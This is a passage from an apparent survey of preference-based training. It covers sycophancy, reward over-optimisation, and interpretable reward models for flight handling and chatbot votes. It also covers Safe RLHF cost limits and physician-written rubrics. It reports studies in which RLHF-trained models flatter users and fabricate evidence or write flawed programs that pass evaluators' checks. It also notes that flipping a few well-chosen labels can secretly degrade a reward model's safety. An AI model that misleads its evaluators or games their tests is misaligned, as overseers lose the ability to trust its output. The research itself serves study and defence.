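In the example with a score gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the corrections that keep agreement from rising, this one changes the trained model least. However, it does not reduce the original 20%, and it requires software that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs, which is much of what a medical system would need to get right. The team did not test the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

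### Over-optimisation

The persuasive wrong answers on prompt B are an example of over-optimisation, in which the learned score rises while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

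For best-of-N selection, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain is highest at $d=a/2b$ and back to zero at $d=a/b$. Since $d$ is a square root, a system with four times the best divergence has lost everything it gained.

The usual safeguard is the divergence penalty in the RLHF objective. In these experiments the penalty acted only like stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates judged by GPT-4 follow a similar curve in methods of this type. Correcting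 for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse an idealised model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

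where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ here is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that, more optimisation can't add anything and may do harm.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selection from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion. A formula based on $\log M$ fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, and would require 150 million. A hospital that pays specialists to compare answers could not come close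 to affording either number.

These experiments measure how far a small reward model departs from a gold model. In the ChatGPT case, the model may have learned accurately what users approved of, but users approved of bad answers. Comparison with a gold model can't reveal that kind of failure, because the gold model is correct by definition.

### Reward models and surface features

Several superficial qualities can raise the score a reward model gives an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions, exaggerating that quality without changing anything else. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the team checked how often four reward models disagreed with the majority's preference. A reward model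 that chose at random would disagree about half the time.

On average, the reward models' choices differed from people's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in over 50%, which is worse than chance. Across the five qualities, the correlation between the exaggerated quality and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. The paper calls the qualities nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the opposite signs matter more, because they mean that people slightly disliked what the reward models rewarded.

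The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. A reward model can turn such mild preferences into strong ones. Some clinicians prefer longer answers, and a reward model could amplify that preference in the same way.

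Flattery followed a different pattern. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people in 40.6% of individual cases. Three commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace annotators with such judges therefore risk rewarding flattery more than people would.

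The team used counterfactual training to repair the reward models. They added training pairs that rank a good answer above a rejected answer rewritten to exaggerate one of the five qualities.

| Quality | Change in disagreement with people after counterfactual training |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |
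| Average | −6.9 points (39.4% to 32.5%) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original models favoured flattery slightly less than people did and lists about as much. The increase for flattery isn't necessarily a loss, because a reward model that penalises flattery more than people do may be preferable in a hospital. But even after the repair, the reward models' choices differed from people's in about a third of cases. The repair also works only for qualities developers have already identified.

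### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

If training rewards approval, a model may learn to win approval for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and two tasks where the correct result was known. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to test it.

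For the passage questions, the team trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

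| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models made up evidence or quoted the passage selectively, and they wrote flawed programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, although nobody had asked for this or designed a reward to encourage it.

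The experiment in the second row is the closest to ordinary preference training, because its reward came from pairwise choices. Before the model was trained on that reward, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers used for this measurement. Afterwards, they accepted 70.2%. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time and no special knowledge of the passages. A specialist with an hour would catch more errors, but few doctors can spend that long checking a discharge summary.

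The result also weakens human review as a safeguard. A hospital might train a model on doctors' choices and then ask doctors to check its output. If training has made errors harder to notice, the reviewers will miss more of them than doctors did before training, and the measured failure rate may fall while the true rate stays the same.

### Whether preferences are to blame

OpenAI's account contains a defence of user feedback. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. On this view, the fault lay in how the company combined and weighted its signals. Two studies from 2026 give this defence some support.

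*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its three tests covered giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions and excessive emotional validation. After the models had learned to imitate example conversations, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five.

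This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence that human preferences don't contribute to it. Many of the example conversations came from commercial models that had already undergone preference training, so the sycophancy could have passed from one model to another, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The three models were also trained on prepared sets of pairs rather than live ratings by users. In all three, the preferred answers in the training pairs showed more of an internal pattern linked to sycophancy than the rejected ones did.

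Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three public datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early set of preference pairs, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate, because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

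Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the idea that annotators generally teach models to flatter. But a small preference can have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.35. If a reward model attributed that whole gap to agreement, ideal training with $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by about 35. The team didn't train a model on the choices, so they couldn't observe such an effect.

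They also showed that sycophancy can grow without any human votes. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small language model on an automated judge's scores for each. One judge's instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For every value, the model trained to show it agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained to show its opposite, by an average of 2.95 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

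The defence is therefore right that human choices don't have to produce sycophancy and that other signals can produce it. But OpenAI believes that user approval was safe only while another signal outweighed it. A developer who relies on the same arrangement needs a second signal that detects false agreement, and can't set that signal's weight by asking which version users like better.

### Sycophancy in recent models

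Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The makers of these models have since released newer ones. Depending on the model, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% (about six messages) to 47.88%, so low sycophancy is achievable on a test like this. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. A model may therefore be least likely to object when a patient has firmly decided against a treatment.

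Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. However, the profiles were synthetic, and the test doesn't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

The smaller open models did much worse when users pushed back. Yang and colleagues asked them mathematical and medical questions, then challenged their correct answers with increasingly forceful objections, some backed by citations. The finished models scored 43% to 68% for switching from a correct answer to a wrong one.

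A hospital could not adopt any of these percentages as a failure rate. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to evidence that results change substantially when the user's message is phrased as a question instead of a statement. It also points to concerns that researchers seldom check automated judges against people's perception of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee's team did check its judge, which disagreed with the human majority on 24 of 299 examples (8%). A judge with that error rate can distinguish a model that fails on half the messages from one that rarely fails, but it can't establish that a model's true failure rate is 0.18%.

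## Explaining a learned preference in flight handling and chatbot votes

OpenAI discovered what its April 2025 update had learned only after millions of people had used it. Developers might catch such a problem before release if they could see what a set of choices favours, or what a reward model has learned from those choices. Researchers have tried replacing the neural network that scores outputs with a model simple enough for people to read. They have also used the usual methods and then analysed the recorded choices or the reward model's internal numbers.

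### A reward model in the form of a decision tree

Experienced pilots can recognise good handling of a fast jet but often can't explain what makes it good. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, tried to turn such judgements into readable rules. Their "reward tree" applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each second of a flight, such as whether the aircraft is below a certain altitude. Each path ends in a "leaf", which holds a score. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, argue for using the method in aviation, where they consider a readable model crucial.

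In these experiments, a formula rather than a pilot picked the better flight in each pair, because the team expected that collecting pilots' choices would be costly and hard to organise. They planned a later test with human preferences.

The simulated jet had three tasks, each lasting 20 to 25 seconds. It had to join another aircraft in formation, chase one that turned at random, or approach a runway. For the chase, the hidden formula gave each second the reward

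$$-\big(\,|d-20|+10\,e+5\,\phi+100\,[h<50]\,\big)$$

$d$ is the distance to the other jet, $e$ is how far the nose points away from it, $\phi$ is the roll angle and $h$ is the altitude. The square bracket equals 1 when $h$ is below 50 and 0 otherwise. The learning program received only the choices and 30 measurements per second of flight, which the team had drawn up with aerospace engineers. It had no access to the formula.

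The program first applies the Bradley–Terry model to the choices to give each whole flight a score. It then spreads these scores over the leaves. If flight $i$ has score $g_i$, lasts $T_i$ seconds and spends $n_{il}$ of them in leaf $l$, the leaf's score is

$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

A leaf therefore scores well if popular flights spent a lot of time there. Suppose three 20-second flights score 40, 20 and 0, and a tree sorts each second of flight by altitude and then by whether the other jet is more than 40 away.

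| Flight | Flight score | Seconds below 50 | Seconds above 50, far | Seconds above 50, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Leaf score** | | **0** | **1.0** | **1.4** |

Each second is worth 2 points in the first flight, 1 in the second flight and 0 in the third. The "near" leaf's score is the average over its 25 seconds, $(15\times2+5\times1+5\times0)/25$, or 1.4. Adding up the leaf scores second by second gives the three flights 26, 22 and 12 points, which puts them in the right order.

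The program chooses the questions by starting with a single leaf and adding whichever rule most reduces the number of choices it predicts wrongly. With one leaf, all three flights get the same total, and a tie counts as an error, so all three comparisons are wrong. An altitude rule gives totals of 24, 24 and 12 and corrects two. A distance rule would correct none if the third flight was near the other jet during its ten low seconds, because both leaves would then score 1. The program picks the altitude rule, then splits the upper leaf by distance to correct the last comparison.

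During pruning, the program removes rules one at a time and keeps the version with the lowest total of errors plus a small penalty for each leaf. The penalty is 0.005 in the 2023 paper, so if errors are measured as a share of 1,000 choices, a rule has to correct about five errors to be kept.

A reader can also spot a fault in the three-leaf tree. Five seconds far from the other jet earn 5 points, but one second below the altitude limit followed by four seconds nearby earns 5.6, so the tree would reward a pilot for breaking the limit to catch up. Pairwise choices don't record how serious the breach is, so the fault could easily remain with more data, but an engineer who sees the leaf scores can fix it by lowering one of them.

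### What the trees got right and wrong

In the main experiments, the program learned from 1,000 choices among 200 flights. The team then trained a simulated pilot on each learned reward and scored its flying with the hidden formula. The table below shows medians of ten runs, where 0 means the pilot flew as well as one trained directly on the formula and 1 means it flew no better than at random. The last column gives results for an older way of growing trees, which groups seconds from flights with similar scores instead of counting wrong predictions.

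| Task | Neural network | Tree, fewest wrong choices | Tree, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Trees with about 20 leaves did slightly worse than the neural networks on every task. The gap was widest for formation flying, where the true reward had the simplest formula. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may catch up as the true reward becomes more complicated, though three tasks are too few to establish this. Performance held up with a quarter of the data and with error rates of up to about 20%. The errors were generated randomly, so the result doesn't cover mistakes that most experts share.

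The best chase tree, which had 17 leaves, reproduced the altitude limit of 50 and gave low scores below it. An engineer can trace that low score to the data behind it. The low-altitude region contains 30 seconds from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had entered that region and the other had visited the neighbouring one, and the formula always rated the flight that stayed out as better.

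The tree had not learned that the ideal distance was 20. The lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so distance alone could not make it score a jet at 20 differently from one about to hit the other aircraft. One leaf had a high score based on a single second of one good flight, when the jet was more than 73 away. A neural network could contain similar faults that nobody would find by reading it.

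The team could recognise these faults because they knew the formula. With real pilots there would be no formula to compare against, so an expert would have to judge from the tree whether 43.3 is a sensible threshold. It is reasonable to ask this of a pilot, but the experiments didn't test whether pilots can do it.

### Finding features in recorded votes

Reward trees depend on a list of meaningful measurements, such as distance and roll angle for a jet, but a chatbot's answer has no obvious equivalent. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) built such a list automatically for seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

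They first converted each answer to an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list of numbers representing how the two differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses this difference as a few features. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two answers, it computes

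$$z=\mathrm{Top}_K\big(W(e_A-e_B)+b\big),\qquad e_A-e_B\approx Vz+c$$

Training adjusts $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ until the right-hand side reproduces the original difference as closely as possible, but $\mathrm{Top}_K$ sets all but the strongest features to zero. The team allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair. With so few, the network can reproduce the difference well only if each feature captures a contrast that recurs across many pairs, and people can often name such contrasts. A feature's value is positive when answer A shows it more and negative when answer B does.

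To name a feature, the team showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what set the answers apart. A smaller model then applied the proposed name to 300 other pairs. The team dropped any name that didn't reliably match the feature's values.

They used the votes only in the last step. For each feature $j$, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

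where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows how strongly the feature predicts votes between answers of equal length. The team also reported a simpler figure, the difference between an answer's chance of winning when it shows the feature more than its rival and when it shows it less.

Finding the features before using the votes is useful because choices carry no information about a quality on which the two answers never differ. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction to talk about values, but the PRISM answers differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question, while the Community Alignment answers differed in content. A hospital could run the same check before paying specialists to compare answers. If none of the features concerned doses or contraindications, the model would probably learn little about either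 from the specialists' choices.

### What people voted for

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
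| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

In LMArena, a change of −31 points means an answer that refuses beats one that doesn't about 35% of the time, since 35% and 65% are roughly 31 points apart. By the same arithmetic, an HH-RLHF answer that engages with a violent or illegal request still wins about 43% of the time. That figure may be so high because annotators judged part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness instead of harmlessness. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix datasets may be combining contradictory preferences about refusal.

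In the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal values, one answer typically refused a toxic request that the other fulfilled, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. But the feature covers 16% of pairs, and weaker cases may include needless refusals that voters were right to reject. Another LMArena feature, for producing explicit content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only 1 point. The −31-point effect therefore combines a preference for unsafe content with a general dislike of refusals, and the regression doesn't separate the two.

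For medicine, the penalty for expressing uncertainty in HH-RLHF is at least as worrying. It is as large as the penalty for engaging with violent or illegal requests, and it applies to more than twice as many pairs. The annotators may simply have wanted an answer when one was available, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid admitting doubt even when a doctor should admit it.

The sustainability feature's name is correct but can still mislead. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left, so hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain why they marked down sustainability. The examples suggest that they did so because it was irrelevant to the request. In one, someone who asked for help building a website got a lecture on renewable energy, and the annotator chose the other answer. A reward model might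 still learn to mark down sustainability even in answers where it matters.

The same regressions can show which preferences vary between people. In Community Alignment, answers in prose instead of lists lost 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer prose. Adjusting this one feature for each annotator improved predictions slightly. A hospital could similarly let doctors choose a summary's layout without letting personal taste affect which warnings appear. Some effects also varied with country and politics, much as finished reward models match some groups' opinions better than others'.

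### How much of the vote the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features could predict votes they had not used for fitting. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the regression gives answer A a better chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model trained on the same votes.

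The team reports that the features capture 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which leaves about a third of the predictable signal unexplained. Most of that loss occurs before the sparse autoencoder is applied, since a classifier using the full embeddings reached only 77%. The features captured 93% of the signal on LMArena but 30% on HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF findings above describe only a small part of what a reward model would learn from that dataset. The missing part could include rare dangers, because a feature has to recur across many pairs to be among the 32.

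The team also compared the features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model found that at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This is some evidence that the features reflect what people notice, but the test was lenient. The model was instructed to count a match if the explanation mentioned the same subject, even if the annotator expressed the opposite preference. People are also unreliable at reporting why they chose something, so even a perfect match wouldn't establish the real reason.

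Three outside machine-learning researchers judged all 47 features they reviewed understandable and 41 helpful. The method also found more predictors of votes than Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier approach in which a language model reads pairs of responses and proposes written principles. Of the method's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. None of the principles captured the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

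None of this shows that a feature causes people's votes. Answers with lists might win because they are better organised or because stronger models tend to write lists. A better test of cause is to rewrite an answer to change one quality and ask people to choose again, as Bharadwaj's team did for flattery and jargon. Cause matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because the model can pick up any feature that correlates with votes.

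### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues then tried to repair the LMArena data. They ranked the pairs by the refusal feature and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest values, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. This changed only a small share of the data, since the two LMArena releases they used originally contained about 240,000 votes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each version of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models.

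Accuracy on the safety questions rose fivefold, from 8.9% to 46.2%, which the paper reports as "+37%" (percentage points). Random choice would score 25%, so the original reward model did much worse than chance, which means it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

This is strong evidence that the feature identified votes that led the reward model to favour unsafe behaviour. But the repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and nobody used it to train a chatbot.

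The team also didn't report whether the change led the reward model to favour unnecessary refusals. It could have, because the method reverses votes according to a feature's strength without anyone reviewing each pair. One of the team's printed examples is a refusal to write a dark interview with a plane-crash survivor that hints at cannibalism. Many readers would find that refusal overcautious. On medical data, the same procedure could reward a model for refusing to discuss overdoses with a nurse who needs to know the antidote. A safer procedure would use the feature to find suspect pairs and have clinicians decide which votes to reverse.

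Reversing the votes also changed the ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, enough to raise its expected win rate from 50% to 66% against a model that had been its equal. The ratings of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

### Features inside a reward model

Analysing the votes shows what a reward model could learn from them, but the model may learn something else. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down the activations three-quarters of the way through the network.

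To find the features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activity on the preferred answers, $h_i^+$, with its activity on the rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on the text that activated them. The team kept the 32 features that received a 5. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

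The features also give each training pair a safety score. To test whether this score was meaningful, the team either reversed the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour or removed the pairs that least favoured it. They then trained new reward models and tested them on the original RewardBench. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the training pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
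|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% reversed at random | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.5% reversed by feature score | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5% reversed at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% reversed by feature score | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 4% removed at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| 4% removed by feature score | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen pairs harmed safety far more than reversing ten times as many at random. The chat score barely changed, so a developer who checked only general quality would miss the damage. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the method this way.

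The improvement from removing pairs is less convincing. At best, removing them raised the safety score by 1.9 points. But reversing 0.5% of labels at random, which should do slight harm if anything, raised it by 0.9, so much of the gain could be chance. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points from the same treatment.

The top-ranked feature also shows that a feature's name can mislead. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score of 0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as active on the preferred answers, which were supposed to be safer. The feature may respond to answers that discuss harmful material in order to reject it. An auditor relying on the name alone could conclude that the reward model was rewarding harm. *SparseRM* (2025) also builds a reward model from such features. Its ten most prominent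 features for telling truthful answers from false ones include one named for untrue remarks and another for jokes and pranks, and the paper counts only four of the ten as directly about correctness.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the features part of the reward model itself. Their design, called SARM, cuts a language model off halfway, passes its internal numbers through a sparse autoencoder and computes the reward as a weighted sum:

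$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

If a feature for ethical considerations has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.6 to an answer's score. A developer who wants to reward the feature more can double its weight, which raises this answer's score by another 0.6 and doesn't affect answers without the feature. Zhang and colleagues report that adjusting a group of safety features this way shifted scores on the intended data with little effect elsewhere, and that SARM outperformed conventional reward models.

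In SARM, a feature's contribution to the score is calculated arithmetically, so the feature clearly affects the score. Its meaning is less certain, because the team trained the autoencoder on the original language model and froze it, then kept training the layers that feed it. A feature that was clear at first may have become less so. GPT-4o named the features after this training, and that order helps but doesn't guarantee that each feature still has a single meaning.

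SARM is also much harder to read as a whole than a reward tree. A person can check all 17 leaves of a tree in an afternoon, but the version of SARM built on an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, and up to 192 of them can contribute to a single score. An auditor can look up why SARM scored one answer well, but has to rely on automatically generated feature names to find out what it rewards in general.

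### From a readable reward to the behaviour it trains

Explaining the votes or the reward model doesn't explain the generator trained on them. Neither Movva's team nor Shi's trained a generator on its repaired data, so their results go no further than the reward model. A list of the features that usually matter may also omit those that earn high scores for the rare bad outputs that strong optimisation favours.

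The flight experiments are more informative here because the team trained a simulated pilot on each tree. The pilot plans by using five neural networks to predict the results of possible manoeuvres ten steps ahead. An engineer can read the reward the pilot is trying to earn, but not the predictions it relies on, and a wrong prediction can cause a crash even if the reward is right.

In 500 test flights with the best chase tree, the pilot dropped below the altitude limit eight times, even though the tree had learned the limit and gave low flight a low score. The failure rate was 1.6%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.9%. Bewley and colleagues don't claim that the simulator is realistic. For one training flight that also broke the limit, they printed the tree's second-by-second explanation of the score, which rose for 16 seconds as the jet closed in, then fell sharply when it sank below 50.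 The explanation shows when the error happened and which rule the pilot broke, but not why the pilot flew that low.

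## Safety as a separate training signal

In ordinary preference training, a single score represents safety along with everything else annotators like. Developers can instead give safety its own signal. One way is to collect separate judgements of harm and set a limit on harm. Another is to write down what a good answer must contain and reward the model for each requirement it meets. Both approaches make the developer's intentions clearer, but a model can satisfy both and still give dangerous answers.

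### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to someone who asks how to become a serial killer can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and harmful otherwise.

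The team trained a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness choices and a cost model $c$ on the judgements of harm. If annotators judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,c(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,c(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This supplies the fixed zero point that pairwise choices lack, so when both answers to a question are dangerous, both can have positive costs.

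Training then looks for the most helpful model whose average cost stays within a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

To enforce the limit, the team gave each answer the net score $r-\lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below the limit, but never goes below zero. Suppose the limit is zero and the model can give either a detailed, harmful answer with reward 3 and cost 2, or a careful one with reward 1 and cost −1.

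| $\lambda$ | Net score of the harmful answer | Net score of the careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

With $\lambda=0$, training favours the harmful answer, so the average cost rises above zero and $\lambda$ increases. With $\lambda=1$, training favours the careful answer. The two answers score equally at $\lambda=2/3$. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the highest-reward mixture that meets the cost limit contains one harmful answer in three, because $\tfrac13\times2+\tfrac23\times(-1)=0$.

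Separating the two judgements seems to help. Dai and colleagues report that human evaluators found a 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports better results on both qualities from separate preferences than from a single combined preference. But as the example shows, a limit on the average doesn't prevent harmful answers.

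Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their alternative replaces each cost with $\max(c,0)$, so a very safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one. This reduced the number of unsafe answers.

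An average can obscure rare failures even more easily. If one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is about −0.99, well below a limit of zero. The cost also doesn't measure how serious an injury is. A cost of 5 corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.3% that an annotator will label the answer harmful. Annotators might be equally sure about advice that causes a rash and advice that causes a death, and the pairwise term, like any pairwise score, doesn't record how much worse the death is.

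Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit on each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee even the average limit, and adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of costs, aiming for a trained model that is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. This goal covers severe failures, but it is easy to meet if the reference model is dangerous, and a developer who samples a few thousand answers will see few, if any, examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000. All of these methods also depend on a learned cost model, so they treat a dangerous answer as safe if that model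 misses the danger.

### From physicians' choices to written criteria

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used physicians' preferences to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. They started with 103,575 questions from public preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-5.1 select the 7,034 that concerned medicine. Each question came with two answers and an ordinary user's vote between them.

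Three physicians then chose between the answers to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs. Their choices matched the users' votes only 60% to 64% of the time, so a hospital can't assume that votes from the general public reflect clinical judgement. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria that the preferred answer should meet. One physician corrected the draft, and another checked the result. The two agreed in the first round on 75.3% of the rubrics and needed two or three rounds for the others.

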